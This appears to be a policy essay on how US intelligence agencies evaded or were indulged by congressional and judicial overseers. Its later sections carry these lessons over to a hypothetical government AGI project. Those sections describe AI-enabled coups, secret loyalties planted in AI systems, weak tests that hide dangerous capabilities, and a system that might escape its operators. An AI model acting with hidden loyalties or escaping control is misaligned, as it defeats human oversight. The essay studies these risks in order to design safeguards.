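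Five of the seven cases involve both evasion and acquiescence, but the overseers who were evaded were usually not the ones who acquiesced. Officials kept ordinary committee members ignorant of the surveillance and interrogation programmes while committee leaders acquiesced. The NSA misinformed judges about its searches of telephone records while well-informed committees let the law continue. The two views of intelligence history can both be right about the same programme because they often describe different overseers.

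Some conduct is still hard to classify as evasion or acquiescence, including Saltonstall's preference for not knowing, the House committee's silence about the mining, and the Section 702 judges' approval of new rules after serious violations. The telephone case involved both, because the court acquiesced in the collection while the NSA misled it about the searches.

Only the Page case is almost purely evasion. No case is purely acquiescence, which should make anyone cautious about blaming overseers alone.

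### Complaints and shocks

The best-known theory of congressional oversight comes from McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). The paper distinguishes "police patrols", in which Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, from "fire alarms", in which Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to notice a violation, complain and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz thought that Congress relied mainly on fire alarms and that this was sensible. If a farmer's subsidy cheque doesn't arrive, he will phone his representative, who can learn of the mistake without auditing the agriculture department. An agency that expects such calls also has a reason to follow the rules.

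Alarms fail when the people affected don't know what has happened to them or can't tell anyone. Customers whose call records went to the NSA were not told, and the CIA's prisoners could not contact anyone outside. The timing of disclosure in the seven cases fits this account, though four or five programmes are too few to establish a rule. The mines damaged foreign ships, and the public learned of the CIA's part within about three months. The warrantless interceptions stayed secret for more than four years, and proof of the telephone collection took almost twelve years to emerge.

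Loch Johnson, a political scientist who worked for the Church Committee, applied the theory to intelligence in *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (2003). He wrote that alarms are rare in this field because it has few interest groups and reporters struggle to see into it. From 1975 to 2003, he counted roughly three years of intense inquiry that outside events had forced on Congress. The rest of the time, oversight depended on a few motivated members, above all the chairs.

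Johnson's later book, *Spy Watching*, is more critical of oversight between scandals. *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes* (Slick 2018), a review by a former CIA officer, reports his conclusion that the committees reliably act as firefighters, responding to scandals, but only rarely as policemen, looking for problems beforehand. In his account, a shock leads to an investigation, perhaps a new law, and a period of closer oversight, until attention drifts and the next scandal begins. He thinks investigations are usually triggered by sustained media coverage.

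This describes the table well. Hughes–Ryan, the Casey Accords, the 2008 act and the 2015 ban on bulk collection all followed exposure. Slick notes that Johnson himself regarded the Snowden leaks as a poor fit, because months of front-page coverage produced only a modest response in Congress. But ending bulk collection was not a trivial change, even though a court ruling and an expiring law helped to force it.

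A shock can also make overseers more deferential. Johnson called the years after the attacks of September 2001 an "Era of Congressional Acquiescence". He observed that during the joint inquiry into the attacks, members allowed the FBI to investigate and polygraph their own committee over leaks, although the FBI was one of the agencies they were investigating. After newspapers exposed the warrantless surveillance, Congress eventually gave the government broader powers and protected the telephone companies. How legislators respond to a shock depends on whether they are more afraid of the agencies or of another attack.

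Neither theory explains Roberts's conduct in 2003. He didn't need a newspaper report to prompt him, because his predecessor had asked for a review of the interrogation techniques and the request was before him.

### What members gain by asking

The political scientist Amy Zegart gives a more basic explanation in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*. She argues that members of Congress have little to gain by mastering intelligence. Iowa's senators learn about farming because Iowans reward them for it, but no state's voters reward expertise in intelligence in the same way. Members cannot discuss their committee work with voters or hold fund-raisers around it. Of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2008, only two had ever worked for an intelligence agency. Graham told her that learning the basics took about half of a senator's eight-year term on the committee.

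In 2005 the House intelligence committee held 23 hearings, counting closed ones, while the foreign affairs committee held 104. Zegart acknowledges that hearings are an imperfect measure of oversight, because staff also phone agencies and officials may drop a plan for fear of a hearing. But a committee staff member estimated that fewer than half the members came in to read the classified material at all.

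The intelligence committees' control over money is also weaker than it looks, because they authorise programmes but the appropriations committees provide the funds. Agencies can bypass an intelligence committee that objects, and few outsiders can see them do it. In 2004 Rockefeller revealed that the Senate intelligence committee had voted twice, with support from both parties, to kill a costly satellite programme, and that the appropriators had overruled it both times.

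Zegart doubts that oversight would improve much even if the executive branch briefed Congress fully and immediately on everything, because a briefing is only as good as the questions members ask. The bulk telephone programme comes close to a test of this, since the committees were well informed and Congress still extended the law twice. Rockefeller's complaint in 2003 that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer also supports her view.

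The years before 1976 are much harder to explain on her account. Russell faced no term limit and had the experience and budgetary power that she thinks today's members lack. He mainly lacked the desire to know more. Johnson recounts that in 1973 Stennis, Russell's successor, cut off a CIA director who was trying to describe operations abroad: "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know!" Longer terms and a single budget committee might help members who want to ask hard questions, but would not make other members want to ask them.

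Electoral rewards also cannot explain the behavior of the surveillance court, whose judges have life tenure and do not face voters. Their difficulty is getting the facts. After the Snowden leaks, Walton said that the court was "forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information" it received and could not investigate violations itself.

### Who controls the security agencies

*National Security and Double Government* (Glennon 2014) quotes Walton's remark as evidence for a broader theory. Michael Glennon, a law professor who had been legal counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, borrowed the idea from Walter Bagehot, a Victorian writer on the English constitution. Bagehot thought that Britain had one set of institutions that impressed the public and another that governed. Glennon argues that in the United States, Congress, the courts and the president appear to control security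 policy, but a network of officials who manage the military, intelligence and law enforcement agencies largely decides it. His main evidence is that Obama, after campaigning against Bush's counterterrorism policies, kept most of them.

Glennon explains overseers' acquiescence without assuming a conspiracy. Legislators must have an opinion on everything from medical taxes to Syrian rebels, so they defer to specialists. They also fear being told that an attack would not have happened if only they had voted for some programme. Officials draft bills, lobby members and wait outside the chamber during debates to supply arguments. Judges have ways to avoid a decision, such as ruling that a plaintiff cannot prove he was under surveillance when the proof is secret.

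Glennon's account of Congress and the courts fits much of the table, but his claim that presidential control is "nominal" does not. Presidents approved the mining and the warrantless surveillance, and in 1976 both the Church and Pike committees found that the CIA had generally followed the executive branch's direction. In March 2004 career and appointed officials at the Justice Department and the FBI resisted a programme that the White House wanted. *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* makes a similar objection, citing policies on Iran, Israel and Cuba that the White House led.

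The lapse of Section 702 is further evidence against Glennon, since the agencies campaigned for renewal and lost, partly because of the president. He has since adjusted his view. According to the Cato Institute's *National Security and the Image of Public Harmony*, he thinks the appearance of harmony between elected officials and the security bureaucracy collapsed in the Trump years. His original theory is also hard to test, because it explains away counterexamples. In the 2014 article, he dismissed court rulings against the government as just numerous enough to "preserve the façade".

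Jack Goldsmith, the Justice Department lawyer who refused to support the surveillance programme in 2004, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same continuity between Bush and Obama. In *Obama*, a summary of his book *Power and Constraint*, he argues that Obama kept most of Bush's policies because other institutions had by then "vetted, altered, and blessed" them. He concedes that Congress often seemed "feckless" as an overseer, and gives most of the credit to reporters, judges, government lawyers, inspectors general and civil liberties groups, who forced the president to explain himself and change course. He thinks these constraints made the surviving programmes legitimate and the presidency stronger.

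The Federation of American Scientists' (2012) review of Goldsmith's book contrasted his account with the conventional one, in which oversight bodies were passive and secrecy was rampant. The table partly supports both accounts. Goldsmith is right about who corrected the programmes. Interceptions that began on the president's authority alone were eventually governed by a statute and overseen by a court, and he credits an investigator inside the CIA with helping to change the interrogation programme long before the public knew of the abuses.

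But his account works poorly for the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. When his book appeared in 2012, the agency was still collecting them under a secret interpretation of the law. A court and Congress had formally reviewed and approved the programme, though both had at times lacked the full facts. In 2015 an appeals court found it unlawful. Approval makes a programme legitimate only if the people who approve it understand it and could have refused.

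Other critics doubt how much the constraints achieved. One law review article, *An Insufficiently Accountable Presidency*, considers *Power and Constraint* too optimistic, because senior officials went unpunished for torture and for sending prisoners abroad in secret. Zeisberg (2012), in *Review of Jack Goldsmith, Power and Constraint*, notes that Obama's decision to continue certain Republican policies itself legitimated presidential power. If so, some of that legitimacy came from a change of party and not from scrutiny. Glennon adds that, as of 2010, fewer than 4 per cent of releases from Guantánamo had followed a judge's order.

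Goldsmith has also claimed, as Glennon quotes him, that nothing significant happens in American intelligence without the intelligence committees "or some subset" knowing about it. That is false if Panetta's account of the CIA's killing teams is right. It is literally true of the surveillance and interrogation programmes, but the subset was at first four people who could not consult their colleagues.

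### How a briefing becomes cover

Evasion and acquiescence also make each other more likely. When officials tell a few legislators about part of a secret programme, the legislators usually cannot check the account or share it. They object privately, if at all. When the programme becomes public, officials can cite the briefing and the lack of public protest as evidence of consent.

Since the 1980s, intelligence officials and their defenders have cited briefings to Congress as evidence that members knew about or supported disputed programmes. The CIA counted the briefings at which the mining of Nicaragua's harbours had come up, and its defenders later counted those on interrogation. In March 2004, the supposed support of the Gang of Eight helped Hayden decide to continue the surveillance without the Justice Department's approval. After the inspectors general reported on it, he insisted that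 top members had been well informed. In HuffPost's *Bush's Secret Spy Programs*, he recalls wanting them to know that the programme was "bigger than a bread box". A member who knows only that a programme is large has little basis for objecting to it on legal grounds, but she knows enough for others to hold her responsible.

Secrecy also makes it hard for people who know the facts to correct a misleading public statement, and their silence or vagueness makes the statement look true. HuffPost reports that the Justice Department's inspector general found that Gonzales's 2007 testimony had "the effect of misleading" people who did not know the programme, though he had not intended this. Members of Congress who did know it could contradict him only in general terms, and the same was true of Clapper's answer in 2013.

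Congress's silence may even acquire legal force. Glennon cites *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, a 1981 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a president's power to suspend Americans' claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. Those settlements were public, so Congress could have objected. The argument that Congress had ratified the bulk collection of telephone records would have extended similar reasoning to a secret programme. The appeals court rejected that argument in 2015, in one of the few rulings to limit the use of briefings as cover.

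Acquiescence in turn makes evasion easier. By accepting the Gang of Four custom, committee leaders had stopped insisting on briefings for their full committees. This gave the White House a precedent for its restricted briefings in 2001, so it did not have to win an argument with the committees.

Members who have accepted a programme may also come to defend it. The AP's *Torture report provided rare public accountability for CIA* notes that most intelligence committee members defended the NSA after the Snowden leaks, having heard about its programmes in secret for years from officials who thought them crucial. Feinstein was among them. She trusted the NSA on the strength of briefings but lost faith in the CIA after her staff read its own files on interrogation, and she told the AP that with an ordinary briefing "you don't know what gets left out".

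Tighter oversight could also encourage concealment. The book *When Should State Secrets Stay Secret?* (2015) argues that stronger oversight mechanisms lead to greater secrecy. The CIA's destruction of its tapes when an outside inquiry was in prospect is a good example. But the claim is doubtful as a general rule, because the CIA was extremely secretive in the 1950s, when hardly anyone oversaw it.

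### The programmes nobody has found

The table includes only cases that somebody exposed, so it omits both programmes that remain secret and oversight's successes. If a senator's private question persuaded an agency to drop a bad plan, the public would probably never hear of it. The table therefore makes oversight look worse than it is, though nobody can say by how much.

It may also distort the balance between evasion and acquiescence. Suppose an administration hides ten programmes from every overseer and tells a few committee leaders about ten others. Nobody on a committee can ask about the hidden ten, and an inspector general without clearance cannot audit them. Reporters eventually find one of the hidden programmes and three of the others. A historian would count three cases of acquiescence and one of evasion, although there were ten of each. The killing teams show how this could happen,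 because the committees learned of the teams only when a new CIA director decided to disclose them.

There is also a bias the other way, because overseers who feel deceived have good reason to say so publicly, as Goldwater and Feinstein did, while those who went along have reason to keep quiet. This affects how people describe the programmes afterwards more than which programmes appear in the table, since newspapers and insiders exposed most of them. On balance, the known cases probably favour the acquiescence reading too much, because evasion that is never discovered can't be counted.

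Even a programme that the public knows about can be impossible to classify as evasion or acquiescence. The AP reported in 2015 that the intelligence committees had never examined the CIA's drone strikes the way they had examined its interrogations. Staff could watch videos of strikes, but usually did not see the cables and raw reports behind a decision to kill. Feinstein said that the committees had received regular updates and that the CIA was very careful. She may have been right, but the committees had also heard reassuring accounts of the interrogation programme until their staff read the cables.

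The best partial remedy is to examine files that nobody has complained about. Among the seven cases, Horowitz's review of 29 other FBI applications comes closest to doing so, although the Page scandal prompted it. Those applications were careless but, by the Justice Department's own count of material errors, much less misleading than the ones that became famous.

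## Defiant agencies or deferential overseers in an AGI project

As far as the public knows, no American intelligence agency is building AGI. Private companies build the leading AI systems, and the government mostly tests them, buys them and tries to protect them from theft. But an agency-run project would answer to the same committees, judges and inspectors general as the programmes in the seven cases. People who expect or fear such a project disagree about whether those checks would restrain it.

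### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Donald Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a White House task force on AI. Trump calls it the Super Intelligence Force because he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". It is meant to coordinate federal agencies' work on AI and keep the United States ahead of other countries, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

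Clayton has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They adopted a charter on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that this gave the task force 120 days to report, so its report is due around 12 February 2027. It will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The president's science advisers will write a separate study of the risks that covers "model control and accountability".

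Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* noted that the task force will not do AI research itself. Nor did it discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account that Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, cites from Bloomberg. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reported that Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Michael will design a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require such warnings. For now the companies' promises are voluntary, made in an accord that several of them signed at the White House in September.

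The Justice Department has set up its own task force, which Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, described as the department's main link to Clayton's task force. The founding memo lets the new group ask federal prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI investigation or bring charges, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Such coordination is ordinary, but if the government ran its own AI project, the same rule could give the department's leaders early notice of any criminal inquiry into it.

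Congress has done little in response. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation. Josh Gottheimer, another House Democrat, asked whether it would produce real protections or serve as public relations. By mid-October, Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026). Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates AI (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026), and the Democrats who take control of both chambers in January 2027 have yet to show what they would do about it.

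The intelligence agencies were becoming more involved with the leading AI systems before Clayton's appointment. An executive order of 2 June directed federal agencies to develop ways to evaluate advanced systems, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). That month Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that national security agencies had until October to set up a partnership with the leading companies to share threat intelligence, attack AI systems together to find weaknesses, and help secure them. The Washington Post reported that intelligence agencies had sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. These steps would give the agencies much of the access and many of the contacts they would need to start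 an AGI project.

### The argument for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that officials will come to see AI much smarter than people as a decisive military technology, and that no president will leave it to start-ups. He thinks this could happen without outright nationalisation, since the companies might merge more or less voluntarily or work for the Pentagon as Boeing does. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars.

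He gives several reasons why this would be better than leaving the work to companies. He doubts that any private firm can keep its systems from Chinese spies, and he thinks the discovery of a theft could start the project. Competing companies also have an incentive to rush past safety problems, whereas a single project with a clear lead could slow down. He also does not want a chief executive to command the most powerful weapon in the world. He notes that Americans control their nuclear weapons through one chain of command rather than letting many companies own arsenals. Courts, laws and generals' refusal to follow illegal orders have long restrained that chain of command.

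Aschenbrenner's main claim is a prediction, and by December 2026 it had neither come true nor failed. He notes that the Manhattan Project also began slowly. In 1939 the government formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 after months of delay, and the full effort to build a bomb began only at the end of 1941. Someone who shares his expectations might see the Super Intelligence Force as a similar committee, though many government committees produce only a report.

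He mentions Congress only briefly, writing that it would have to be involved because of the money and for the sake of checks and balances. He defers the details, including which committees would oversee the project and what they could see.

### Exclusive use of powerful AI

The research group Forethought drew nearly the opposite advice from some of the same facts. Its *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI better than top human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. It recommends that governments avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and that they "coup-proof" any project they start.

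Forethought describes three dangers. Leaders could replace the people who work for them with AI systems that obey only them. Someone inside a project could give its systems a hidden loyalty, which those systems would then build into the next generation. A few officials or executives could keep the strongest systems for themselves, perhaps by citing security. An official with exclusive access could use it to plan a political campaign, find legal loopholes or break into military systems, while everyone else still had to rely on human advisers.

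All of this depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, as Forethought acknowledges, and the first two dangers also require institutions such as the armed forces to adopt it widely. But exclusive access could arise even if nobody wanted to seize power. Officials restricted knowledge of the NSA's warrantless surveillance for reasons most of them probably thought sound. Officials in an AGI project could likewise limit a system to a handful of users to reduce the risk of theft.

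### Why a project might defy its overseers

The strongest reason to expect defiance is that AI could remove the need for cooperative staff. In March 2004 the Justice Department and the FBI could force President Bush to change the surveillance programme because their leaders were prepared to resign and he could not easily do without them. AI systems trained to do a lawyer's or engineer's job would not resign in protest. Forethought notes that a project could develop new weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle. Most of the seven programmes became public at least partly because an insider talked to a reporter, an investigator or a colleague, and a project run by ten people and a million copies of an AI system would have only ten insiders who could do so.

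A project could also hide what its systems can do. A test of an AI system measures only what the testers get it to do, so a weak test can make a powerful system look harmless. Officials who wanted to avoid attention could choose weak tests, or stop testing once a score approached a limit. They could also mislead overseers unintentionally. The NSA did this over its alert list, partly because no single person understood the whole system. An AGI project's staff are likely to understand their AI system less well than the NSA understood its database.

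There are reasons to doubt this. Human staff would still do much of the work in the project's early years, and Forethought itself expects pressure to make government systems follow the law and not just their leaders' wishes. A system could be built to refuse illegal orders more consistently than an anxious employee would. Instructions to AI systems can also be logged, whereas Allen Dulles and the committee chairmen often talked privately and wrote nothing down. But a log protects overseers only if the project cannot alter it, and the CIA destroyed its interrogation tapes when it feared an inquiry.

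### Why overseers might defer

A project would not need to hide anything if its overseers were unwilling to stop it. The few legislators with access would depend on the project for almost everything they knew about it, including the results of its safety tests. They could read that a system had scored 12 per cent on a test of dangerous skills, but could not tell whether the test was any good. Jay Rockefeller felt unable to evaluate the NSA's surveillance programme in 2003, which was much simpler than an AGI project would be.

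Rivalry with China could make overseers deferential, as the fear of terrorism did after 2001. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and in September he rejected calls for a pause in AI development, pointing out that other countries were continuing. Aschenbrenner imagines officials deciding whether to delay training for three months when safety results are unclear and intelligence reports suggest that China has just stolen their system. A committee chair in that situation would find it very hard to vote for delay, because she would share the blame if China then won, but nobody would question her if she let the project continue and nothing went wrong.

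In that situation the intelligence community would also supply the evidence on both sides, running the tests of how dangerous the system was and writing the reports on how close China was. The "scary memos" that supported each renewal of the warrantless surveillance served a similar purpose. A report on a Chinese laboratory could be the only document that overseers were unable to check, even if it were completely honest.

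The opposing argument is that AI matters more to voters than most intelligence work does. Zegart's point that members of Congress gain little by mastering intelligence would hardly apply to a project that needed trillions of dollars and affected most people's jobs. The House split evenly over warrants for FBI searches in 2024, and Congress let Section 702 lapse two years later despite the agencies' warnings. Congress would also have to vote on the project's funding, which would be too large to hide in the defence budget the way Congress hid the CIA's early funding. But open votes on funding would not require anyone to explain what the project had built.

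### If the president gives the order

Presidents ordered or approved five of the seven disputed programmes, so an agency that defied Congress over AGI might well be obeying the White House. In January 1986 a president's instruction was enough to keep the congressional committees from hearing about arms sales to Iran. The law now requires the president personally to keep them informed, but the committees would have to enforce that duty against him.

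In 2026 the president also showed how easily he could change who ran the intelligence community. Trump made Bill Pulte its acting head in June. Jim Himes and Mark Warner warned Pulte not to use a temporary post to make lasting decisions on staff or declassification, according to *Lawmakers warn acting intelligence chief against major workforce changes* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A Techdirt commentary objected that the 2004 law creating the job requires "extensive national security expertise". Trump later replaced Pulte with Clayton, whom the Senate confirmed, but for weeks a loyal official with little relevant experience had held the post. If an AGI project had been under that post, Pulte would have controlled it too.

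In one of Forethought's scenarios, military systems are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on what to do when the two conflict. This is a realistic problem for whoever writes the rules. Axios reported in June that the Pentagon had three months to update its directive on autonomous weapons to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command". A system designed only to obey might carry out an unlawful order that a general might refuse, and there would be no refusal for anyone to notice.

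Overseers are also more likely to defer when the president directs the project. Votes on the CIA interrogation study divided mostly by party once Republicans saw it as an attack on a Republican administration. If the president's party controlled both chambers, its committee leaders could know of a worrying test result and still have strong reasons not to embarrass him.

### A project crosses a threshold

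Suppose Congress has funded a secret AGI project, Larkspur, under the Director of National Intelligence. Its rules list dangerous capabilities that should lead to a pause in training. Testers discover that the latest system can break into the controls of a power grid without human help, one of the listed capabilities. A pause would last three months. The director has just read a report that a Chinese rival is four months behind, and he wants to continue training.

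The notification laws do not mention test results. Whether Congress hears about one depends mainly on whether the director considers it a significant intelligence activity. He could argue that the committees already know about Larkspur and that a test result is merely part of it. William Casey made nearly the same argument about the mines in Nicaragua's harbours. Casey later agreed to report significant new steps in covert action, but building an AI system is not covert action.

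| Event | Who must hear | When | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials set up Larkspur as a controlled access programme | Party leaders, and the intelligence and appropriations committees of both chambers | Before it begins | Object, refuse money |
| Testers find the capability | Nobody outside the project, unless officials judge it significant | Within about 14 days of that judgement, if they make it | The intelligence committees could question the director and protest to the president |
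| The regular briefing falls due | The leaders and the four committees | At least twice a year | The same, if the briefing covers the test |
| A tester complains, and the inspector general finds a serious or flagrant problem | The director, then Congress | The director has seven days to pass it on | The inspector general could recommend a pause but not order one |
| The president approves a secret attack on a foreign grid with the system | Both intelligence committees, or the Gang of Eight | Normally before the attack | Protest, seek to cut off funds |

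The table omits the surveillance court, which would have no case to hear unless Larkspur wanted surveillance orders or new rules for handling Section 702 material. Even then, the judge would rule on how the system could use Americans' messages and could not stop the training.

Oversight also depends too much on the director, who runs the project, judges whether a discovery is significant, gives the briefings and receives the inspector general's report about himself. He can block an inquiry by the intelligence community's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, but he must then tell the committees within seven days. That notice would alert them that there was something to ask about, and it might be their best chance of learning what he didn't want them to know.

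In the defiant version, the director might declare the test unrealistic, order an easier one, and report this to nobody. One tester might object and lose her access. Unless she went to the inspector general, overseers would hear nothing until the next regular briefing five months later, and then only that Larkspur was meeting its goals.

In the deferential version, he calls in the chairwoman and vice chairman of the Senate committee on Wednesday. He shows them the true test result and the report on China, and explains why he doesn't want to pause. They aren't allowed to bring specialists. The chairwoman asks whether the system could escape, and he tells her the engineers think it very unlikely. She says she is uneasy but understands, and the vice chairman agrees. Training continues on Thursday. If a newspaper later learns of the test, the director will say the committee's leaders supported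 him.

The same system keeps running in both versions. A truthful independent test would probably have changed the outcome of the defiant version by revealing to the committees a fact the director was hiding. It would have changed much less in the deferential version, since the chairwoman already knew the truth and let the training continue.

She could have done more. No statute seems to stop her from telling the rest of her committee, and the full committee might have persuaded the president to order a pause. But the committees could not order one themselves. They would need a law or a cut in funding, which takes both chambers and probably a president willing to sign. Congress acted quickly by its standards when it ended funding for the Contras in 1984, about nine months after the first mines were laid. Forethought estimates that advanced systems might do a month's or even a year's thinking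 in a day. If so, a single copy of Larkspur's system could do between 14 months' and 14 years' thinking in the fortnight officials have to send a notice.

### Testing the safeguards

Forethought and others propose many protections for a government AGI project. Six of them resemble measures that legislators or judges have already tried on intelligence agencies, so there is some evidence of their likely effect.

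Briefings on the CIA's interrogations did not lead the full Senate committee to investigate, but what its staff read in the agency's cables did. Congress extended the law despite the five-page paper on bulk telephone records. Giving more people the same summary seems to achieve little. Telling more members about Larkspur's tests would help if they also received the raw results and had staff who could study them. The secrecy argument is weaker here than it was for sources and methods, because a description of what a system can do need not reveal how to build it.

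The evidence is strongest for independent technical staff, mostly because oversight went so badly without them. Nobody at the surveillance court could examine the NSA's computers, and the NSA's alert list broke the rules for nearly three years before government lawyers noticed. The General Accounting Office did have auditors, but it gave up on auditing the CIA in 1962 because the agency refused it meaningful access. An inspector of an AGI project would therefore need a legal right to run her own tests on a copy of the system that the project had not prepared for her. Forethought recommends more technical capacity in both the executive branch and Congress, but it warns that a project far ahead of its overseers might still hide a secret loyalty from them. Many of the people able to inspect the project would also have worked for it or want to.

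**Outside advocates in court.** When Judge Boasberg heard from outside advocates in 2018 and rejected the FBI's search rules, he had a clear statute to enforce. In the Carter Page case, an advocate would probably have lacked the crucial facts, as the judges did. No court now has the power to approve a training run, so Congress would have to create one and specify what the project must prove. A judge is much better suited to deciding whether the project ran the required tests and the system passed them than whether the system is safe. An advocate with her own experts could contest the answer.

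Section 215's expiry date forced an open debate on bulk collection in 2015, but at earlier deadlines, when the programme was still secret, Congress only renewed the law. Section 702 collection continued after the law had lapsed. A similar gap would be worse in an AGI project, because a trained system would keep working after the law that funded it expired. An expiry date would matter only if the computers were also shut down or control of them passed to someone else.

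**Duties to publish.** Because the surveillance court's 2022 ruling was published, Congress had the facts it argued over in 2024. But the executive branch missed its legal deadline to publish the March 2026 ruling or a summary of it, and as of early December it had faced no consequences. A rule requiring an AGI project to announce each threshold it crosses would need an automatic penalty, such as a freeze on funding for the next training run. The announcements could also help China by showing how far the project had got. A short notice giving only the type of danger and the date would reduce that risk but not remove it.

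**Protected whistleblowing.** Snowden's leak to journalists did more than any other disclosure to end the bulk collection of telephone records. Legal channels worked best in 2004, when senior officials could read the legal opinions and threaten to resign. Most engineers on Larkspur would have neither advantage, and the official they complained about might control their clearances. A direct line to the committees would help a lone tester if the committees had staff who could understand her concerns. Whistleblower protections would not help if AI systems had replaced the people who would have spoken up.

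These measures mainly deal with an agency that hides things. Only the adversary, the expiry date and the penalty for not publishing would put pressure on an overseer who knew the facts and preferred to do nothing, because each forces a decision that somebody has to defend. In the Larkspur example, if training had to stop until both committees voted to resume, the chairwoman could no longer feel uneasy but do nothing. Her committee might still vote to resume, but it would have to take responsibility for that decision.

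Such a rule would be a large change, because Congress has deliberately refused to require its committees' approval for intelligence activities. A president could object that the rule interfered with his command of the armed forces. The Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot give its committees a veto over executive decisions without passing a law, so the rule would probably have to work through Congress's control of funding.

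### Where the analogy breaks

The seven cases are a poor guide to an AGI project in several respects, most seriously in timing. Overseers corrected the earlier programmes after months or years, usually when there was still something left to correct. The mining stopped, the CIA closed its prisons, and the NSA deleted or lost access to records. If an AI system escaped its operators' control or helped a small group take power, an inquiry five years later would be too late to undo the harm. Forethought argues that a group that seized power with advanced AI might keep it indefinitely.

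Evasion and acquiescence also require someone in the agency to know the truth. In an AGI project, perhaps nobody would. The engineers might sincerely report that a system was safe, the committees might believe them, and both could be wrong. The NSA's errors of 2006 to 2009 were a mild version of this problem, but an expert could have found them by examining the computers. Nobody yet knows how to inspect an advanced AI system and be sure what it would do, so more honesty or more courage among the overseers would not solve the problem.

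Earlier agencies could not threaten their overseers. The worst case of an agency acting against them, the CIA's search of Senate staff files in 2014, ended in an apology. An agency with an AGI system that could plan better than its critics, read their messages and find legal grounds to ignore them would be a greater threat, and might not need to apologise for such a search.

Some of the differences could make oversight easier. An AGI project would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity, so it would be much harder to hide than a wiretap. Overseers could also use AI, and a capable system could search the CIA's interrogation records far faster than the Senate staff did. Forethought recommends that projects share powerful systems with several independent bodies, and an oversight committee would be an obvious choice. But the committee would need a system that the agency had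 not built or altered, or it would again be relying on the agency's own account.

### Would companies be less accountable?

Aschenbrenner would reply that this compares a government project with an ideal, when the real alternative is a handful of chief executives. Even a badly overseen agency has more overseers than a company does. An agency head must report to committees, faces an inspector general and can be removed by an elected president, while a chief executive answers to a board and investors. He notes that one AI company's special governance structure collapsed the first time anyone tested it. He also thinks the companies' internal controls are so poor that an employee could misuse their systems without anyone noticing.

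This is a good argument, and Forethought accepts part of it. It considers leaders inside AI projects, including company chiefs, the people most likely to plant secret loyalties, and it doesn't think having several companies removes the danger. But it judges the risk to be significantly higher if one project is alone at the frontier. Rival companies can test each other's products, hire each other's unhappy engineers and complain to regulators. An agency with a classified monopoly would face none of that. The government can also act as an outside check on private companies, whereas a government project would have to check itself.

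Aschenbrenner trusts the chain of command, but several of the checks he lists depend on people, such as generals who refuse illegal orders, officials who threaten to resign and civil servants who talk to inspectors. Those checks barely worked in March 2004, and an AI workforce would remove them. His comparison with nuclear weapons fails because AI, unlike a warhead, could replace the people who are supposed to refuse to use it.

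The choice may be less clear in practice, since his own version of the project is a joint venture of companies under government direction. Such a venture could combine the weaknesses of both arrangements. An AI company in a secret partnership could ask Congress for the kind of immunity telephone companies received in 2008. It could also keep its methods from the public as trade secrets, while the government kept the results classified.
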